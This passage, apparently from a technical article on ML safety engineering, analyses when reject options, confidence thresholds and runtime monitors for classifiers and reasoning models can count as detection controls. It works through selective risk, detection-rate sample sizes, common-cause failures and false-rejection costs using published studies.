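The binomial bound for classifiers also applies to language models once a grader has labeled the accepted answers. With the agreement check, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 3,030 answers, and about 390 were wrong. If nobody tuned the check on these questions, the bound with δ = 0.001 limits selective risk to roughly 15% for new questions of the same kind. Certifying a selective risk of 1% would require a score that separates repeated wrong answers from repeated right ones, which agreement can't do.

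The guarantee bounds the risk measured with the grader's labels, which can differ from the true risk. If the grader marks one in five wrong answers as correct and makes no other mistakes, a certified risk of 1% allows a true risk of up to 1.25%.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and wrong chains tend to be longer than correct ones. Abstaining at the end avoids the error but wastes the computation. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to decide after every token whether to continue:

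1. Let the model solve many problems, and label each complete solution right or wrong.
2. Train the probe to predict that label from the model's activations at every position in the solution.
3. On a new problem, stop as soon as the predicted chance of a correct final answer falls below a threshold.

As in Chow's rule, the right threshold depends on how much the fallback is worth compared with a correct answer.

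Davidov and colleagues tested two small models on mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench when the system abstained on 90% of them. The baselines decided whether to abstain based on the question alone or after the first 100 tokens.

| Model | No abstention | Best baseline | Stopping at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
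| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

At this setting, Phi-3-mini correctly answers about 6 problems in 100, compared with 16 if it never abstains. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a less extreme setting avoided 40–45% of the errors by abstaining on 10% of the problems. This raised accuracy on the answered problems from 87–88% to 92%.

One baseline asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly. On mathematics, this often did no better than never abstaining. It did better in a test of avoiding toxic text, where it was the strongest baseline. However, it eliminated toxic responses only at 60% abstention, compared with 30% for the probe.

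The main comparison leaves out a probe that judges the finished answer. Such a probe would have more information and might rank answers better, but it would save no computation. Stopping early also discards answers that the model would have corrected later. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as deciding from the question alone, but the proof assumes that the probe's probabilities are exact. The rule can do worse than a decision at a later fixed point if the model often corrects its solutions before that point.

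They set the threshold on held-out problems to reach a target abstention rate, and the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. This controls coverage but not the error rate among accepted answers, which would need a separate test on new labeled problems.

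## Whether a reject option can count as a detection control

In the analysis of the lesion-finding system near the start, lowering the detection score from 10 to 5 would halve the risk priority number. An analyst who justifies the lower score with a reject option has to establish five premises:

1. The rule catches a known share of the errors that matter.
2. That share holds in operation.
3. The rule does not fail for the same reasons as the model.
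4. The fallback acts correctly and in time.
5. False rejections do not lead operators to disable the rule.

The fallback belongs on this list because an alarm alone prevents nothing. According to Quality Training Portal, a training company's website, in the automotive analysis that rates monitoring during operation, whether a detected failure keeps its original severity depends on the system's response. Engineers who analyze electronics call the share of faults that their safety mechanisms cover "diagnostic coverage", and *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* applies the term to steering systems. The closest equivalent for a classifier is the error detection rate.

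### Low selective risk without detection

Suppose a classifier makes 140 errors on 10,000 inputs. Its rule rejects 200 inputs and catches 42 of the errors.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 9,702 | 158 | 9,860 |
| Wrong | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Selective risk is 98/9,800, or 1.0%, which would satisfy many requirements. But the error detection rate is only 42/140, or 30%, so 70% of the errors reach the user unnoticed. The rule is still much better than rejecting 200 inputs at random, which would have caught about three errors. Selective risk is low mainly because the classifier was wrong on only 1.4% of inputs before any were rejected.

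The classifier from the first section had a higher selective risk, 1.67%, although its rule caught 70% of the errors. Users are still better off with the new system, which has 98 silent failures compared with the first classifier's 150. That advantage comes from accuracy, so an analyst should record it as a lower failure rate, not better detection.

An analyst can also easily count the same rejections twice. The first classifier was wrong on 5% of inputs and had a silent failure rate of 1.5% after rejection. If the analyst enters 1.5% as the failure rate and then credits the rule with catching 70% of failures, the result is 0.45% instead of the correct 1.5%.

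A detection rate averaged over all errors can be high even when the rule misses most of the dangerous ones. If 20 of the 140 errors are dangerous and the rule catches two of those, its detection rate for dangerous errors is 10%. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) instead scores how safe the system is with and without its monitor. The difference, called the safety gain, is small if the monitor catches mostly harmless errors.

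### How many errors a detection claim needs

If a rule catches a share d of errors, it catches all of n independent errors with probability dⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 90%, a developer needs at least 29 errors, and 29 is enough only if the rule catches every one, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

| Detection rate to show | Errors needed, all caught | Errors needed, one missed | Labeled inputs at a 1% error rate, all caught | Labeled inputs at a 0.1% error rate, all caught |
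| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

It is harder to test whether a reject option catches 99% of errors when the classifier is better, because there are fewer errors to test it on. Showing 99% detection with 95% confidence requires 299 errors, all of them rejected, which takes about 30,000 labeled inputs at a 1% error rate. Showing with the same confidence that selective risk is at most 1% takes only 299 accepted predictions without an error.

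A rule must also be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A rule that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29, and it would have to catch 97.6% to have a 50% chance.

Engineers use this arithmetic to test inspection methods for cracks. NASA requires a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence for flaws in fracture-critical metal spaceflight hardware. A NASA guide to smaller tests gives 29 flawed specimens as the standard number. According to *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, the agency uses this binomial method to qualify special inspection procedures.

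Each crack test uses cracks of one size, and the result applies only to that size, as AFGROW, a website on crack growth, explains. Likewise, catching 29 blurry images doesn't show that a reject rule will catch sharp images that the model confidently mislabels, so each dangerous kind of error needs its own sample. A laboratory can make cracked specimens to order, but a developer who creates errors by distorting images may be testing a different kind of failure from the one of interest.

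The errors must also be independent, which neighboring video frames are not, and the developer must fix the threshold before counting them.

### When the detection rate changes

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested what happens when developers choose a threshold without examples of future failures. They built 24 monitors, using four scores on two networks for each of three image datasets. They tested each monitor on ordinary images mixed with one of nine threats, such as new classes, blur or adversarial changes.

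The thresholds worked best when the developers tuned them on ordinary images plus examples of the threat they would face. When the developers didn't know which threat to expect, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than adding the other eight threats, because the varied threats spread the scores so widely that the chosen threshold suited none of them well.

The ordinary images used for tuning included the networks' ordinary errors and lacked only the unfamiliar failures. The study therefore gives no reason to avoid setting a threshold for in-distribution errors while the inputs stay the same, but it shows that a detection rate measured on those errors can't be assumed to hold for others.

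The metric used to choose the rejection threshold also matters. When Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by the F1 score of the alarms, the monitor rejected every evaluation image in 116 of 864 trials. They got better results with the geometric mean of the error detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted, which is zero if the monitor rejects everything. This also did better on balanced measures than the common practice of accepting 95% of correct predictions, which sets no minimum for the error detection rate.

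The detection rate can also change when the developer improves the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages of training. They let each version drive until it crashed, then replayed the same trips with a laser-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective. The monitored car could even become less safe while the network driving without the monitor became safer.

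For example, suppose the old network causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometers and the monitor resolves 90, leaving 10 crashes. The new network causes only 40, but they are harder, and the monitor resolves only 25 of them. That leaves 15 crashes, whereas an analyst who reused the old 90% detection rate would expect 4.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), provide real figures for the same problem. They study classifiers designed to fail only by rejecting, so that the surrounding system has to handle missing answers instead of wrong ones. One design checks the input before the classifier runs. The table shows the results of one such checker in front of two classifiers for network attacks:

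| Classifier | Error rate without the checker | Inputs rejected | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 12.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 26.9% | 22.2% | 5.8% |

The checker rejected the same share of inputs in both cases, but the two classifiers made different errors. For naive Bayes, it caught fewer errors than random rejection, which would have caught about 22%. A detection rate applies only to a particular pair of classifier and checker, so a developer who retrains either one has to measure it again.

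Data from operation can show whether the rate still holds. Ferreira and colleagues report in their survey that companies commonly store huge numbers of frames while a system runs and label them later. As with the X-ray films, the labeled data has to include a random sample of accepted inputs. In the 140-error example, suppose reviewers check all 200 rejected inputs and a random 1,000 of the accepted ones, and find 10 errors among those 1,000. They would estimate 98 silent failures and a detection rate of 30%. With 95% confidence, the rate would be at least about 20%.

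### Failures with a common cause

The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), like the camera-based monitors described earlier, takes the same inputs as the model it checks, so both can fail at the same time.

A second network doesn't necessarily solve this. Khokhar and colleagues measured how often each of two systems gave a wrong answer and accepted it, which they call a double fault. A DenseNet image network with a confidence threshold did this on 5.1% of inputs. An AlexNet network with a confidence threshold and a separate network that checked the inputs did it on 5.6%.

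If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on about 0.3% of inputs. In the measurements, both failed on about 4%, so the second system also failed silently on roughly three-quarters of the inputs where the first did. That is more than ten times the rate expected under independence, although the paper calls such overlaps very low. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over three datasets. Some of the overlap may come from wrong labels or from the altered images that made up 20% of each test set.

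A detection rate measured on the model's own errors already includes such shared failures. For claims that go beyond that test, the relevant evidence is a count of shared failures by cause.

### What happens after a rejection

If a rule catches 90% of errors and the fallback handles 80% of those correctly, the system prevents 72% of the errors. The fallback therefore needs its own test on the inputs that the rule rejects. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may overstate their accuracy on rejected cases, which tend to be harder.

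The same reject rule may count as a detection control on a train but not on an aircraft, because the right fallback depends on the system. Khokhar and colleagues note that a car can skip an uncertain traffic sign if it recognizes the sign early enough to brake. Traditional railway systems treat a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty, so repeated rejections would lead to a safe stop. An aircraft can't stop, so its designers have to provide a way to continue without the answer.

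In medicine, the fallback is usually a doctor. Albzour and Lam propose that a classifier for Pap smears should clear the cells it is confident about and refer the rest to a cytopathologist, a specialist in examining cells. Their averaged model could accept at most about 668 of the 917 images without an error. It would refer the other 249, including all 14 abnormal cells that it labeled as normal.

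The threshold was chosen after seeing where the first error fell in the test results, so catching 14 out of 14 does not establish even a detection rate of at least 81% with 95% confidence. It would if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

The study is retrospective, and no cytopathologist reviewed the referred cells, so it can't show how many of the 14 a specialist would have corrected. Nearly three-quarters of the images show abnormal cells, whereas most slides in a screening program are negative. In practice, a reviewer might have to look through many normal cells to find each mistake and become less attentive.

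A clinical study would support credit for human review only if it followed deferred cases to the final diagnosis, with doctors working under their usual time pressure. It should also report whether the doctors saw the model's label, because a wrong label could influence them.

### The price in false rejections

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits set for the system. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. The third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections.

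The test had 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network hadn't seen in training. A predicted box counted as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.7, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table converts the published results into the measures used here:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
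| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network features | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images and catch about half of the errors. Rejecting that many images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The first two monitors barely did better than chance on this test, and adding them to the feature monitor lowered selective risk by only 0.4 percentage points, although Dario and colleagues emphasize that the three complement each other.

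An aircraft's operating limits don't detect the network's errors, although there are good reasons to keep the aircraft within them. The image monitor was more useful on deliberately corrupted images, partly because it rejected nearly everything when the corruption was strong.

The feature monitor was the best of the three on ordinary images, but it depends on the network it monitors. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. Under the strongest brightness change, it caught 34% of the errors, so the monitor doesn't always fail when the network does.

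Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. They didn't study how pilots would respond, but a pilot who loses four in ten images, most of them correctly processed, has an obvious reason to switch the monitor off. A long trial that recorded every override and every period when the monitor was inactive would provide direct evidence. An analyst can't credit the monitor with detection while it is inactive.

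False alarms can also do harm while the rule is on. Terrosi and colleagues point out that unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Their simulation did not include this effect.

### What each kind of rule can earn

A raw confidence threshold can count as a detection control for errors on ambiguous inputs, where the model's confidence is low, but it should not count for confident errors. It also has to be tested on the deployed classifier, because no default threshold works in every case. Khokhar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, which rejected nothing with a decision tree because the tree gave every prediction a probability of 1.

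Results with image networks were better but uneven. On pictures of facial expressions, a threshold combined with an input check caught 89.6% of one network's errors. On pictures of flowers, only 30% to 40% of the rejected predictions were wrong. If the fallback can handle that many unnecessary rejections, a threshold with a measured detection rate is a reasonable control for ambiguous cases.

**Learned failure predictors** can count as a detection control for recurring errors like those in their training data. That claim has to be tested on new errors from the final model, and on some tasks the predictors still don't separate failures from successes well enough. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested failure monitors for robots that follow written instructions. On one task, a version of the SAFE detector described earlier had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for a monitor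 that kept learning during operation. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of failures at an AUROC of 0.68 means stopping about 73% of successful runs.

Some apparent gains in detection come from a model that makes fewer errors. For example, the analysis should count the advantage of Deep Gamblers over an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 as a lower failure rate rather than better detection.

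**Certified rules** can earn credit for a limit on how often accepted predictions are wrong, under the conditions of the guarantee. That is a claim about failure frequency. It implies detection only when the classifier errs much more often than the certificate allows:

error detection rate ≥ 1 − (limit on the silent failure rate) / (overall error rate).

With a limit of 1% and an overall error rate of 5%, the rule must catch at least 80% of the errors. If the classifier is wrong on only 1.4% of inputs, the same certificate guarantees that the rule catches only 29% of them. Both rates need confidence bounds, and the guarantee is an average that may not hold for small groups or after the inputs change. A developer who wants credit for detection should certify the detection rate directly, using the error counts given above.

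**External monitors** have the strongest case for counting as detection controls when they use information the model lacks, such as data from a second sensor. They can then be credited with detecting the failures that this information reveals, provided the developer repeats the test after every change to the model. The case is weaker for monitors that only compare inputs with the training data. In a 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues found that such monitors tended to be no more accurate overall than random guessing, and judged them insufficient for safety-critical use.

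A reject option that catches nearly every error may be detecting something other than in-distribution errors. On data from a metro train, Khokhar and colleagues' input checker caught 99.7% of a decision tree's errors, and almost none of its rejections were unnecessary. But about 12% of the test data came from a type of failure missing from the training data, and the tree's error rate was 12.6%. The checker was probably recognizing the new failure type, so the result supports crediting it with novelty detection but provides little evidence about in-distribution errors.

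A monitor may also detect errors so well that it should replace the model. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, which combines several uncertainty measures, including comparisons with other classifiers. On one set of network attacks, a logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of inputs, and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, leaving no errors among the inputs it accepted. On food photographs, SPROUT cut an AlexNet network's silent failure rate from 16.7% to 3.3%, but it helped little on flowers and facial expressions.

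The classifiers inside SPROUT probably had to classify most inputs correctly to identify the logistic regression's errors that precisely. Using the best of these classifiers for the predictions would correct many of those errors and avoid sending more than a fifth of all inputs to a fallback. It might also save time, since SPROUT makes classification four to five times slower. The analyst would then record a lower failure rate, and any detection credit would depend on how many of the new classifier's remaining errors the monitor still detected.
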